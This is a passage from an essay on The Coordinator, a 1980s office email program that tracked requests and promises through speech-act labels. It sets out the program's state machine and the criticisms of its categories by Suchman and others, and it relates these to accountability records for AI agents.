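# Why commitment-tracking office software met resistance, and what that means for holding AI agents to account

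## How The Coordinator turned office mail into requests and promises

The Coordinator was an office email program that Action Technologies of Emeryville, California, sold in the 1980s for IBM-compatible personal computers. Users had to label each message by its purpose. A sender who wanted something chose "Request" before writing, and the recipient chose from a short menu whether to promise it, decline it, propose other terms or report it done. The program used these choices to track who owed what to whom, and by when. In 1988 Flores, Graves and colleagues reported in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* that organisations of many sizes used it every day in sales, finance, planning and general management. They also reported that some new users found it regimenting and that critics called such programs "missionary software".

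The critics were right in one respect, because the program did carry a doctrine. Its designers called it the language/action perspective. They held that people coordinate office work through acts of language, chiefly requests and promises, and that designers should build software around those acts.

Fernando Flores, who led the work, had been finance minister of Chile under Salvador Allende and was still in the cabinet on the day of the coup in September 1973. He spent three years as a political prisoner and later wrote a doctoral thesis at Berkeley, finished in 1981, on management and communication in the office of the future. Terry Winograd came from artificial intelligence, and as a doctoral student at MIT between 1968 and 1970 he wrote SHRDLU, a program for understanding natural language (Stanford University Libraries, *Guide to the Terry Allen Winograd Papers SC1165*). He went on to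 teach computer science at Stanford. A text in SAILDART (1983), an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, mentions years of joint research by the two men. Their book *Understanding Computers and Cognition* appeared in 1986, and their papers illustrate version 1.5 of The Coordinator, which dates from 1987.

Electronic mail had very little structure at the time. *Method and apparatus for structuring and managing human communications*, the patent on The Coordinator, describes the systems then in use. A message had a sender, a receiver, a time and a free-form subject line, and the user could answer or forward it. Some systems also let people attach keywords, sort by sender or date, and clear out old messages automatically. Users had to remember whether a message had asked for anything and whether anybody had agreed to do it. Many machines were not in constant contact.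 Coordinator users in different places exchanged mail by modem over ordinary telephone lines, either directly or through "hub" computers that stored and forwarded messages.

People were still falling behind on their e-mail. Flores and colleagues worked among computer researchers, who adopted e-mail early, and they kept hearing apologies like "I'm two weeks behind in getting through my e-mail".

### Speech acts

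The designers took their categories from the philosophy of language. *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) starts from J. L. Austin's observation, in lectures published posthumously in 1962, that many utterances are not statements. Someone who says "I pronounce you husband and wife" in the right setting creates a marriage rather than describing one. A speech act is something a person does by saying something. Everyday examples include orders, questions, apologies and bets.

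John Searle sorted speech acts into five kinds in 1975. An assertive commits the speaker to the truth of a claim. A directive is meant to get the hearer to do something, which includes answering a question. A commissive commits the speaker to a future action. A declaration makes something so, as when an official pronounces a couple married. An expressive conveys a state of mind, as praise and apologies do. The Coordinator relies mostly on directives and commissives, which Winograd calls requests and promises for short. Both concern a future action, to be taken by the hearer of a request or the speaker of a promise.

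The wording alone does not settle which act somebody has performed. "It's time for lunch" may be an observation or a way of getting people out of the door, depending on who says it to whom. A promise need not contain the word "promise". Flores and colleagues give the examples of "Okay", "You're the boss", a nod and, in some settings, a silence that both sides recognise. Both sides must know the act has taken place, so an apology that nobody hears does not count as one.

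Requests also depend on things left unsaid. Someone who says "Meet me tomorrow at two o'clock" gives the time but assumes the other person knows the place. A request's conditions of fulfilment are everything that must hold before the requester will accept it as met, including what both people take for granted. Winograd calls these "conditions of satisfaction". They exist in the two people's understanding of the request, which may differ, sometimes without either noticing until the work is delivered.

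### Sending and answering a request

The program's main menu for mail, headed "Converse", had "Request" and "Offer" instead of a command for writing a new message. Either one opened what the designers called a conversation for action, a fixed pattern of moves from a request or offer, through a promise, to a declaration that the work was done or dropped. Another entry opened a "conversation for possibilities", in which people could discuss ideas without requesting or promising anything.

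When a user chose "Request", the program prompted them for an addressee, the names of any people who should get copies, a short subject heading, and a domain, which was a keyword that grouped related conversations. Each user had their own domains. In the inventors' example, a lawyer files a request under the client's name, Jones, while Jones files the same conversation under "patent". The program then displayed the question "What is your request?" with an open space where the user could type anything.

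After writing the text of a request, the user could enter three optional dates. The respond-by date was when the requester wanted an answer, and the complete-by date was when they wanted the work done. The alert date set a reminder that only the person who set it could see. Flores and colleagues found that experienced users almost always filled in at least one of the three. If the user left the respond-by or complete-by date blank, the program filled in a date far in the future, so the item stayed on record but did not show up in the calendar.

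The recipient read the request, selected "Answer", and saw eight choices in two columns. The right-hand column held the moves that carried the matter forward:

- Promise, to take the job on.
- Counter-offer, to propose other terms, such as a later date.
- Decline, to refuse.
- Report-completion, for a recipient who had already done what the requester wanted.

The moves on the left were about the exchange itself and did not advance it. "Acknowledge" sent a standard note that the request had arrived. "Free-form" was for any comment or question that didn't fit another move, and "Interim-report" was for news of progress. With "Commit-to-commit", the recipient said when they would promise or refuse, as in "I'll let you know by Thursday."

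Each menu choice generated a message with some text already in it. For a promise, the text was "I promise to do as you request", which the user could change, add to or send unchanged. The designers reported that a surprising number of messages were sent unchanged. Users had to add their own words to the opening request, but they could send many of the later messages just by picking a menu item and pressing the send key.

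The program never analysed what people typed. This was deliberate, even though the team included Winograd, who had earlier written SHRDLU, a program that interpreted English sentences. He calls it a key design issue that people interpret the language and the program works only with what they explicitly declare. His example is a request whose whole text is "Noon?", which is enough for two colleagues who often lunch together. A program could not extract the conditions of fulfilment from that text, because they lie in the colleagues' habits. The program needed only the label, the names and the dates, all of which the sender had supplied.

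As a result, the label could be wrong and the software could not detect it. If a message said "no rush at all" but its complete-by date was the next day, the program tracked the next day's deadline.

### The conversation for action as a state machine

The menus were based on a finite state machine, which is a set of possible states and the moves that lead from one to another. In Winograd's diagram of the conversation for action, a request puts the conversation in State 2, a promise moves it to State 3, a report that the work is done moves it to State 4, and the requester's declaration of satisfaction moves it to State 5, the successful end. Other paths lead to counter-offers, refusals and withdrawals.

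The table describes the machine in more detail, following the rules in the patent text on Google Patents. The "requester" is the person who wants something done, and the "promiser" is the person who receives the request, even before promising anything. The table leaves out comments, reminders and other moves that do not change the state.

| State of the conversation | Moves open to the requester | Moves open to the promiser |
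|---|---|---|
| Request made, no answer yet | Cancel; declare complete | Promise; counter-offer; decline; report completion |
| Promiser has counter-offered | Accept; counter-offer back; decline the counter-offer; cancel; declare complete | Cancel; cancel and make a new promise |
| Promise in force | Cancel; declare complete | Report completion; cancel; cancel and make a new promise |
| Completion reported | Declare complete; decline the report; cancel | None |
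| Promiser has declined, or cancelled a promise | Declare complete | None |
| Requester has cancelled | None | Declare complete |
| Closed | None | None |

The program worked out each menu from the current state and the user's role, so it showed only the moves that made sense at that point. For example, "Decline" disappeared from the recipient's menu once they had promised to do what was asked. Declining is one way to answer a request, but after a promise the requester may have made plans that depend on it, so backing out is a different act with different consequences. The menu therefore offered "Cancel", alone or together with a new promise, and the record showed that the original promise had been made and withdrawn.

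The requester and the promiser in the table have unequal powers. A promiser can report that the work is done, but only the requester can declare the request fulfilled. If the requester declines the report, the promise is back in force. The requester can also close the matter early, for instance if somebody else has already done the job.

The designers called a conversation complete when neither side was waiting for the other to do anything more. This could happen because the requester got what she wanted or because she withdrew the request. By default, the program's lists showed only conversations that were not yet complete.

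In Winograd's published diagram, a refusal or either party's withdrawal ends the conversation at once. In Version 1.5 of The Coordinator, the conversation stayed open after these moves until the other side declared it complete. The inventors reasoned that people do not normally regard a matter as finished until they know the other person has heard the refusal. They also imagined a requester cancelling a request after the promiser had already cancelled a business trip to be available, in which case the promiser may want to respond. One of the ready-made cancellation messages thanked the other person for any work already performed and invited a request for compensation.

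The program stored up to four dates for each conversation. Two were the dates by which the requester and the promiser each owed a reply. The other two were the date by which the requester wanted the work done and the date by which the promiser had promised to do it. An empty slot meant that nobody was waiting for that item, and a conversation with four empty slots was closed. In the inventors' example, Alex asks Robin for a budget by 1 October, and Robin counter-offers 10 October. Until Alex replies, his record shows 1 October as the date he wants and 10 October as the date Robin is willing to meet. When he accepts, both dates become 10 October.

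Each person's computer kept its own copy of the record, and because mail travelled by modem, the copies could differ for a while. One person might promise to do something just as the other cancelled the request. If the receiving program's current state did not allow an incoming move, the program filed it as a free-form comment and left the two people to sort things out.

### A report for Thursday

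Flores and colleagues explain the dates with the example of a financial report that somebody needs for a meeting on Thursday. The meeting determines the complete-by date. The respond-by date has to be early enough that, if the answer is no, the requester can still get the report or the figures elsewhere. Flores and colleagues don't take the example further, but the patent's rules are precise enough to extend it. Suppose Ruth needs the report and asks Paul for it on Monday, with an answer due on Tuesday. He promises to provide it, then fails to deliver.

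The lists in the table are entries on the "Converse" menu, as each person would see them after the event described.

| Day | What happens | Ruth's lists | Paul's lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ruth requests the report | Missing other's response; My requests | Missing my response |
| Tuesday | Paul promises it for Thursday and sets himself an alert for Wednesday | My requests | My promises/offers |
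| Wednesday | The alert comes up; Paul sends an interim report that the branch figures are late | My requests | My promises/offers; Commitments due |
| Thursday | The meeting takes place without the report | My requests; Commitments due | My promises/offers; Commitments due |
| Friday | Paul cancels his promise | Missing my response; My requests | Missing other's response |
| Following Monday | Ruth declares the conversation complete | None | None |

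On Monday, Ruth's request is not among Paul's promises because he hasn't made any. He owes her only an answer. When he makes his promise on Tuesday, the conversation leaves both of their "missing response" lists, since neither is still waiting for a message. The unfinished work appears as a request on Ruth's side and a promise on Paul's.

The program could have helped Ruth on Wednesday. Paul's alert reminds him of the promise a day early, and he can see that he may not be able to keep it. If he had cancelled then, with or without a new promise of partial figures by Thursday noon, she would have had a day to find another source. Instead, he sends an interim report. Ruth might read it as a warning, but it does not change the recorded state of the promise, so her lists look the same as they did on Tuesday.

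On Thursday the promise is broken, but the program still lists the conversation as "promise in force". Only a move by one of the parties can change the state, and there is no state for an overdue promise. The conversation appears in both calendars under that day, and Ruth can send a "Follow-up", a standard reminder that also leaves the state unchanged. The program does nothing else to enforce the promise, and its designers wrote that it had "no magic" for making people keep their word.

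When Paul cancels his promise on Friday, it moves from his list of promises to the items awaiting Ruth's response, because under the rules of Version 1.5 only she can now close the conversation. When she does, the conversation is complete and disappears from everyone's current lists, even though the request was never satisfied. Both their databases keep every move and its date, and either of them can find the record later by searching closed conversations by person, domain or date.

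If Paul had delivered the report on Thursday and chosen "Report-completion", the item would have left his promises at once and gone to Ruth as a response she owed. Suppose the report left out the last quarter. Paul might have thought Ruth hadn't asked for that quarter, while Ruth might have thought any financial report had to include it. She could decline his report, and the promise would go back on his list. The program had no way to settle their disagreement, which would be about the conditions of fulfilment.

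Version 1.5 handled two principal parties, and anyone else was an observer who could do little more than comment. Office work often involves more than two people. A further patent, listed under the same title on Google Patents, added a "delegate" move, which let the recipient of a request open a subsidiary conversation with a third person. This conversation was linked to the first but had its own state and dates.

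This history is relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a person or organisation (the agent's principal) by using tools, sending messages and acting on accounts or files. Anyone who hands work to AI agents needs an accountability layer, meaning shared records, permissions and procedures that show who asked for what, who agreed to do it, what happened and who answers for it. The Coordinator was an early attempt at part of that layer, for offices where all the parties were people.

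## The designers' case for stating commitments openly

The designers asked people to label their messages because they thought the labels named something people were already doing. Flores and colleagues argue that organisations consist of requests and promises, many as slight as a hint and a nod, and that people coordinate their work through them whether or not they notice. On this view, an office with ordinary e-mail depends on commitments as much as an office with The Coordinator does, but its staff have no good way of seeing them.

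The designers meant this to hold in every period and culture, though they knew that people ask and refuse in very different ways. The programmers who adapted The Coordinator to Italian learned to avoid the word for "request", because in Italy only the government requests, while other people "invite". Flores and colleagues argue that there must be some recognisable way of refusing even in Japan, where people are often said never to decline a request. Polite speech may never contain a flat "no", but somebody who has proposed a meeting at two o'clock tomorrow still needs to know whether to turn up.

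That seems right, but it shows only that every office needs ways of making and refusing commitments, not that commitments make up most of what people in offices say to each other. Murray's *Requests at work*, a long-term study of communication in one business setting, gives some independent support for the larger claim. Most of the interactions in that setting were conversations for action, which typically began with a request.

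Murray also says that the recipient of a request can negotiate more than dates and terms, including whether the request is comprehensible, true, sincere and right. The Coordinator had a "Counter-offer" option for a recipient who wanted a later date, but no equivalent for one who thought the sender had no right to ask. Winograd treats "You can't order me to do that!" as part of a separate conversation about the request, outside his diagram of states. A user who felt that way could decline or write a free-form comment, but neither would record what the dispute was about.

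### Why more information would not help

Flores and colleagues call any interruption in the flow of work a "breakdown", even one as minor as a pen running out of ink. They were most concerned with breakdowns in which people misunderstood requests and promises, or had different ideas of what would count as fulfilling them. They thought people were bad at recognising these. An employee will readily complain that invoices take too long to reach the branch offices. Few people, including managers, would name "lack of coordination" as their problem, although they face its consequences every day under other names.

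Software companies were then selling other remedies. Management information systems gave managers more figures, and more recent ones. Decision support systems helped them list alternatives, assess the consequences and choose. Flores and colleagues thought the information systems had largely failed, because managers' main trouble was not a shortage of data. Managers need figures to act, and figures unconnected to any action only add to their reading. Flores and colleagues also objected that decision support assumed somebody had already defined the problem, which is often the hard part in an office.

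Winograd illustrates the difference between the approaches with a nurse who phones the hospital pharmacy, asks which drugs are available and orders one. A designer who thinks in terms of information looks at the drug database and the rules for choosing a drug, while one who takes the language/action perspective looks at the order and what has to happen between the nurse and the pharmacy to complete it.

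The same contrast applies to Ruth's missing financial report. She could have had access to every sales figure in the company and still not known whether Paul was going to write the report. The Coordinator would at least have shown her that he had promised it, and for what day.

This part of the argument is plausible, but the designers offer little evidence for it. They give no figures for the failure of management information systems. They cite the psychologist Sara Kiesler, who warned that an office that only adds technology may end up with more messages to monitor and more unfinished projects, and they describe their own experience of colleagues swamped by e-mail. We can't tell from this evidence how often work fails because a commitment was unclear, rather than because somebody had the wrong facts or too little time.

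### What the labels were supposed to do

A sender who chooses "Request" has to decide that they want something done, and the recipient can see that decision. The lists keep the request in view, and the menu gives a recipient who can't do the job an ordinary way to back out or renegotiate. The designers wrote that people would always make promises they could not or would not keep, and would then need further conversations to deal with the consequences. The program was meant to prompt those conversations while there was still time to act.

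The designers also thought that modern organisations needed explicit commitments more than older communities did. People in a small, close-knit group know each other well enough to tell what a remark means, whereas people in a large organisation often deal with strangers who fill a role. Organisations often cope by prescribing fixed procedures, which make behaviour predictable but leave no room for judgement. Flores and colleagues saw explicit commitments as a way to get some of that predictability without the procedures, because everyone could see who had agreed to do what, and each person still chose what to agree to.

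I think this is the most persuasive thing they say, because it changes what The Coordinator is being compared with.

The program looks stiff compared with a chat in the corridor, but permissive compared with a customer-service system that accepts only one kind of order. The designers placed it between such systems and ordinary e-mail, and they pointed out that e-mail has its own constraints. People had stopped minding that an e-mail needs a named recipient, even though someone speaking in a room can leave it unclear who a remark is meant for.

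The designers also claimed that the program would teach its users. They compared it to a reminder system. Knowing that it is better to finish on time rarely stops people procrastinating. A reminder won't stop them either, but it may get them to ask when they are really going to do the work. In the same way, choosing between "Request" and "Offer" would get users to ask what they were trying to do, and closing a conversation would get them to ask what was still missing. Flores and colleagues expected users to acquire a "new common sense" and to notice requests and promises away from the computer too.

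Flores taught these distinctions before the software existed. Winograd says this teaching showed that people communicate better once they can tell different commitments apart, with or without a computer. If so, the distinctions are useful, but it is hard to know how much the program added to the training. The designers' evidence for the program's own effect is their experience introducing it to customers, and Flores's company sold the program.

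### The hospital ward

Winograd's longest example is a Norwegian hospital ward that treated children with respiratory problems and had no commitment-tracking software. He used Jens Kaasbøll's study of its nurses to show which questions a designer with the language/action perspective would ask there.

Each morning between 8:00 and 9:30, children came to a treatment room carrying scraps of paper on which a doctor had written the day's dose. Winograd interprets the scrap as a request from the doctor to the nurse, even if the two never speak. The nurse reports completion by recording the medicine on a form called the curve sheet. The doctor implicitly declares the request complete by reviewing the records at the next visit. The nurse also depends on the pharmacy, so the doctor's request relies on a second request, which involves its own promise and can fail in its own ways.

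After giving the medicines, the treating nurse sat down with each of the other nurses in turn to compare their papers. On one fairly quiet day this lasted from 9:30 until 13:25, of which at most 30 minutes was effective paperwork. They spent most of the rest waiting, because somebody else had the papers or one of the nurses had to handle an interruption. Updating and comparing records took only a small part of those 30 minutes. The remainder went to small conversations prompted by the papers, in which the nurses worked out which of two conflicting records was right, agreed changes to a medicine, remembered a forgotten test, and looked into why the chemist had not delivered something.

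An analyst looking for wasted effort would want to automate this review. Winograd warns that the small conversations could then disappear, because much of what looks like redundant copying is the nurses' routine way of starting them. A designer could provide for these conversations in another way, but would first have to notice them. In the 1986 version of the paper, Winograd adds that the organisation would have to give the nurses enough contact with each other.

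So the example supports the perspective as a way to find out what a piece of work consists of, but it is less encouraging about records. Kaasbøll noticed that some medicines were missing from the medicine cards and asked about the "mistakes". The treating nurse replied that everybody knew the boy would get his medicines, and that they had been erased from the cards only because he had been in intensive care. A program that checked the cards against the prescriptions would have reported errors that the nurses did not regard as errors. The nurses also had a reason to leave real mistakes out of the Kardex, the file that held each patient's diagnosis and care plan, because patients might sue over them and the hospital might punish them.

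Winograd concludes that explicit records never correspond to an objective reality, because people make them for their own purposes. This is a large concession from someone who helped create a program for tracking commitments. His conclusion is consistent with the program, which recorded only what people declared. But a manager could misread the record as an account of what had happened, and nothing on the screen would show the mistake.

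### The conditions the designers attached

In 1988 Flores and colleagues described the kinds of settings in which they expected The Coordinator to work. They did not want it to carry all office conversation, because they thought talk around the coffeepot had a vital place and that vagueness sometimes serves an important social purpose.

One assumption behind the designers' case was that people broadly agree about roles. The organisation could be hierarchical or democratic, as long as its members were not constantly renegotiating who could ask what of whom. When members are renegotiating this, it can be very useful to suggest something without requesting it, to see how people respond, and the program made that difficult. Labelling a message as a request would also claim authority over the recipient, and answering with a promise would concede that authority. People would then choose labels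 partly to protect their standing, and the record would be a poor guide to the work.

The designers also assumed more cooperation than rivalry, though they did not require everyone to work for the good of all. They gave the example of markets, where competitors still benefit from dealing honestly with each other. The argument needs at least this much cooperation, because a user with a reason to mislead colleagues could report an unfinished job as complete, or send a request mainly to get a refusal on record. Winograd says the language/action perspective is partly blind to conflict, authority and personal relations. He cites a factory study in which schedulers spent nearly half their time in meetings, competing over shop capacity. One worker there said that getting a part out depended on trust "built up over time".

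The designers' case depends above all on users being secure enough to decline requests. Flores and colleagues present this only as an observation about where The Coordinator had been most successful, which was where people were relatively confident of their position and knew which requests they could refuse without fear. A promise is useful to the requester because the other person could have said no. If Paul dare not refuse Ruth, she learns from his "I promise to do as you request" only that he has read her message. She can't plan around it, and when the report fails to appear, the record will show him breaking a promise that he never had a real chance to refuse.

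The designers seem to have thought that the typical office met these conditions, or came close, but they offer no survey of offices as evidence. The successes are also hard to interpret, because an organisation with clear roles and confident staff might well have coordinated its work better than most before it bought the program.

### The complaints they had already heard

New users found the tone of labelled messages unfriendly. The designers understood that a host who glances at his watch and stacks up the papers on his desk is doing something socially different from one who says "I request that you leave". They answered that a group comes to hear the labels differently as its habits develop, so that "Request" eventually stops sounding cold. This is believable for a settled group, but less so for newcomers or people who write to each other twice a year. It also overlooks one purpose of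 a hint, which is to let the other person refuse by not taking it, without either side having to mention the refusal afterwards. A labelled request doesn't allow this, even when people are used to the label.

Other users said the program regimented them by making them sort everything into categories such as "offer" and "request". Flores and colleagues reply that users could always send a free-form message or open a conversation for possibilities, but they call this answer superficial. Because the menu contains "Request", a sender who chooses something else can be understood as not making a request.

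Suppose Ruth writes, "It would be good to see the branch figures before Thursday." In ordinary e-mail, Paul has to judge from what he knows of Ruth whether she is asking for them. If she sends the same sentence as a free-form note in The Coordinator, he also knows that she could have marked it as a request and didn't, so he may reasonably leave it alone. If she did want the figures, she can no longer rely on a hint and has to choose between a blunter message than she would like and one that he may ignore.

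Adding more unlabelled options would not help, because Paul would interpret each of them the same way. His interpretation would change only if people in the office regularly sent real requests as free-form notes. But then the program's lists would miss those requests, and nobody could rely on the lists to show what they owed. So the free-form option can't restore the freedom of ordinary mail without weakening the tracking that the program was for.

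Having admitted this, the designers argue more generally that all language constrains people by giving them some distinctions and not others, so the useful questions are what the program is more constraining than, and what people gain in return. That is fair, but it means weighing benefits against drawbacks, which may fall on different people. The label helps a requester who needs a clear answer but disadvantages a junior employee who would rather have hinted.

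The phrase "missionary software" expressed a broader suspicion that outsiders with a dogmatic theology were imposing social change on people who did not want it. Flores and colleagues answered that people would probably reject, ignore or subvert any program used that way. This is weak reassurance, because employees can't easily reject a program that their employer requires, and they take a risk if they quietly subvert it. The designers preferred to call The Coordinator "educational software", but a missionary might also claim to be educating people, and the difference is whether the people being taught agreed to it.

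They gave a better answer elsewhere in the same paper, writing that designers should work out social changes with the people involved. They accepted that some people would expect, often rightly, to lose by a new system, and that education would not remove the underlying power struggles. All of this depended on how an office introduced the program, and a company could buy The Coordinator and install it without consulting anybody.

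In a reply to a critic, Winograd (1994) defended the categories more modestly, as a basis for building things that people can use and not as a full account of social life. This is easier to accept than the 1988 claim that the distinctions are universal and make up human cooperation. It is also weaker support for the designers' case, because a practical tool has to be judged by how well its categories fit the work people do with it.

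## The objection that talk and work do not fit fixed categories

Conversation analysts tested that fit most closely. They record ordinary talk, transcribe it down to the pauses, and study how each speaker's turn depends on the turn before. *Conversation Analysis* (1990), a review of the field, criticises speech act theorists for working instead from idealised sentences they had made up.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, drew on this research in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993) to argue that The Coordinator's categories misdescribed what people do when they talk and work. She also argued that the categories served managers, which could be true even if they fitted perfectly. Winograd replied, and the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* (1995) printed twelve commentaries on the dispute.

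### When a remark becomes a request

To make a request in the Coordinator, a user chose "Request" before typing the message. This makes sense if a message is already either a request or not one when the user sends it.

In *Presequences and Indirection* (1988), Schegloff examined a recording of a family about to sit down to dinner. The mother says that she and the father are going to different places that evening, and that she wants to talk about where she is going. Her son Russ says he knows where, and he is right. She then asks him, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?"

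Speech act theory offers two interpretations of this sentence. Taken literally, it is a question about whether Russ knows, and he should answer yes or no. Taken indirectly, it is a request for the names, which the theory treats as the ordinary meaning. Russ replies "Who", which fits neither interpretation. People say this when someone has signalled that they have news, for example by saying "Guess who", and they want to hear it. His mother says that she doesn't know. Only then does Russ realise that she was asking him for the names, which he already knew. He says "Oh" and names two women, then adds some of the teachers and the counsellors.

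Schegloff found the same pattern in a phone call between friends, in which the caller asks whether the friend knows where Leo is. The friend says no, waits for news about Leo, and guesses at it before realizing that the caller is looking for him. Schegloff valued such cases because the same listener interprets the same words in two different ways while almost everything else stays the same.

He took these two cases from a small collection of misunderstandings, so they can't show how often this happens, but they do show that listeners don't always start with the interpretation that counts as ordinary in the theory. They are weaker evidence against The Coordinator, because Russ's mother apparently wanted the names, and if her question had reached Russ as a message marked "Request", he would have given them straight away.

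Labels cause more trouble when the speaker has not yet decided what she is doing. In *Speech Acts On Trial*, a survey of the criticisms, Ljungberg and Holm (1996) point out that a speaker's intention may be vague and depend on how the listener responds. Suppose Ruth stops at Paul's desk on Monday and asks whether the branch figures are in. Paul says they aren't, and asks whether she needs them for Thursday. She says it would help. He says he'll ring the branches.

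By the end of this exchange Ruth has made a request and Paul has made a promise, and both would say so on Friday. But her first remark might have been idle curiosity, and it became the start of a request because Paul answered it as one. If he had told her the branches were in chaos, she might have dropped the subject, and her remark would have remained a question.

In The Coordinator, Ruth would have had to choose a label before she knew whether the figures were late or whether Paul had time to chase them. By choosing "Request", she would have asked for something she had not yet decided she wanted. If she had sent a free-form note, Paul could have replied by opening a new conversation with "Offer". The figures might still have arrived, but the record would have shown Paul volunteering, which would mislead anyone who later wanted to know who had asked for them.

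Bowers and Churcher (1988), in *Local and Global Structuring of Computer Mediated Communication*, make the point more generally. Suchman reports their argument that conversation unfolds with a "radical indeterminacy", which causes problems for any system that tracks it by projecting the expected next moves. Designers who ignore this, they argue, end up "unwittingly coercing their users". Bowers and Churcher were working on a message system, Cosmos, so they presumably thought software had some place in office communication. Button (1994), in *What's wrong with speech-act theory*, also criticizes applying one universal set of categories to particular occasions of talk.

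Some philosophers have since tried to build the listener's part into speech act theory. McDonald (2021), in *Reimagining Illocutionary Force*, draws on conversation research to argue that speaker and hearer settle what an utterance does by agreeing on it. So the objection applies to the version of the theory that The Coordinator's designers used, but perhaps not to every version.

A label also needs interpreting, like any other words. Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (a 1985 report, published as a book in 1987) describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Students asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to someone in another room whom they believed to be a counsellor. The answers were random. The students found sensible advice in them, and when two answers conflicted, some decided that the counsellor had learned more in between and changed his mind. This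 is an extreme case, but a colleague who receives the ready-made text "I promise to do as you request" also has to decide how much the sender meant by it.

Some of the other complaints in Ljungberg and Holm's survey are weaker. One is that people often respond to a request by doing what the speaker wants, or by refusing, without making a promise first. That is true of small requests such as passing the salt, but The Coordinator allowed for it, because a recipient who had already done the job could choose "Report-completion" immediately. A promise is more useful when the work will take several days.

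Ljungberg and Holm also cite Allwood's argument that most utterances carry several intentions at once. When Ruth asks on Wednesday whether the figures are in, she may be asking, reminding and complaining, but the program gave each message a single label. They think this matters less in a designed system than in a theory of language, because the designers decide in advance what each message will count as. They still fault the designers for presenting their labels as self-evident without discussing alternatives.

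### What an orderly file leaves out

Suchman makes a similar argument about work in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985). She argues that purposeful action is situated, meaning that people work out what to do in their particular circumstances and use plans and procedures as resources, not as full instructions. Cognitive scientists, by contrast, held that people act by following plans and understand each other by recognising those plans.

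She compares a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see the rest, but nobody can tell from the map alone how it relates to the ground. A model of a DNA molecule, by contrast, has parts that correspond to the parts of the molecule.

Suchman's earlier study of an accounting office, *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), gives a detailed example. In the summer of 1979, she recorded staff at a large corporation as they dealt with suppliers' bills. The procedure was simple in principle. A clerk matched the purchase order with the supplier's invoice and the receiving department's list of what had arrived, then checked the prices and the tax. The office then issued a cheque and filed the documents behind a copy of it.

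An overdue invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. The receiving department had marked all eight items as delivered, but the file of paid bills contained invoices only for items 3 and 8. But the supplier said that paying for items 6 and 7 would complete the order. Either the office had paid for the other four items without keeping a record, or the supplier was wrong.

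The clerk and her supervisor searched separate piles of paper, each commenting aloud on what they found. Then the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was the second page of two. Its $117 tax was too high for the goods listed on that page. The missing first page must have covered the other four items, so the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told her to ring the supplier and ask for page one, as a return favour for the overdue bill they were about to pay.

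In cases like this, Suchman says, the office paid the bill as though the record were complete and filled in the missing documents afterwards. Someone who opened the file a year later would find an order, a delivery, an invoice and a cheque in the proper sequence, but no trace of the clerk's reasoning about the tax. Suchman insists that the staff did not "fake" this orderliness. The procedure specified what the finished file should contain, and the staff met that requirement by putting the file in order.

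This is a single case, and Suchman presents it as suggestive. But accountants have unusually explicit rules about what a proper record contains, so if a written procedure could ever be enough without people working out how to apply it, it should have been enough in this office.

It is less clear that the case counts against The Coordinator. The program did not prescribe how to audit an invoice, and its designers had their own objections to fixed procedures. The transcript also contains a clear example of a conversation for action. The supervisor wants the clerk to ring the supplier, explains what to ask for and adds "Alright?", and the clerk says "Okay." A program could have correctly recorded this as a request and a promise, but it would have had no labels for the search, in which neither of them could ask for page one because neither knew it was missing.

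Some computer scientists at the same Xerox centre agreed with much of this. Fikes and Henderson (1980) argued that office staff carry out procedures in a fundamentally different way from computers, because staff often have to plan and solve problems to work out what to do. Fikes and Henderson wanted to build software that would help staff with this planning and problem-solving.

Sometimes a good answer to a request is not among the moves the program offers. In *Centers of Coordination*, Suchman (1997) describes a pilot who radios an airline's operations room that another plane is at his gate and asks for instructions. The woman who tracks the flights checks the video monitors, a paper log and a flight display. She tells him that the plane should have left ten minutes ago, and adds "Hopefully". Then she sees on a monitor that the ground crew have pulled the passenger stairs away. She tells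 the pilot that the plane should be leaving momentarily, and he thanks her.

She has given the pilot a forecast, and he can judge from her "hopefully" and "should" how far to rely on it. She has not promised him the gate, refused it or proposed a different one. In The Coordinator she could have sent this as a free-form comment or an interim report, but neither would have changed the state of the conversation, so the program would have kept listing his request as unanswered even though he had what he needed.

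### The uses and costs of vagueness

People also leave things vague on purpose. Schegloff gives the example of "Are you doing anything?", asked by someone who may be about to offer an invitation. An invitation usually follows if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, the speaker can drop the idea, which spares both people the embarrassment of a refusal.

Vagueness also leaves people room to withdraw. Bender (2024) repeats an example in which someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks a companion if it is raining. The companion says yes, but when the first person concludes that the companion thinks an umbrella is a good idea, the companion replies, "I didn't say that." In an office, this might be evasive, or it might be a reasonable way for a junior employee to supply a fact without taking responsibility for somebody else's decision.

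The Coordinator made both uses harder, since even a free-form note told the recipient that the sender had chosen not to make a request.

Some of the evidence that vagueness causes problems comes from Suchman's own sources. She quotes John Gumperz, who observed that people often leave a conversation thinking it went very well, then discover they disagree about what was said. Ruth and Paul could part on excellent terms on Monday, each with a different report in mind.

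When people meet face to face, they can often catch such trouble early. Suchman gives the example of a lecturer who sees wrinkled brows and goes over a point again. The sender of an e-mail can't see the reader's reaction. Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, returned to the designers' argument that large organisations need explicit categories because their members can't routinely clear up vagueness in person. This is a good argument for a company with offices in several cities, but a poor one for two people at adjoining desks. It also doesn't help people who want to be tactful, since colleagues in different cities need to save face too.

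### Dance notation

Suchman had written that once the designers reduced conversation to the circles and arrows of their diagram, nobody could describe particular conversations in any other terms. Winograd compared this to saying that nobody could investigate a dance in other terms once Laban had invented a notation for it. He thought only a very narrow-minded user of the notation would stop seeing the dancing.

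He saw the theory as a basis for building tools, so he rejected the claim that action *is* the use of language to get things done, but he was willing to say that it "can be theorized as" that. A theory of this kind is valid if people can build something useful with it, and other theories of the same activity may be valid too. Programmers need fully specified categories in any case, so they have to choose some.

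This is a fair answer to Suchman's sentence, because researchers, including Suchman, kept studying office conversation in many other terms after The Coordinator appeared.

The comparison with dance notation works less well for the program's users. Dancers can perform without touching the notation, but Coordinator users had to choose a menu item to send a message, so labeling was part of the conversation. A manager who looked through the records later would not have seen the interaction itself. He could read the messages as well as their labels, which is more than a notation would give him, but he would find only what people had put in writing. Flores and colleagues, who included Winograd, had conceded that any set of distinctions leaves some things out of view.

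### Revealing a structure or imposing one

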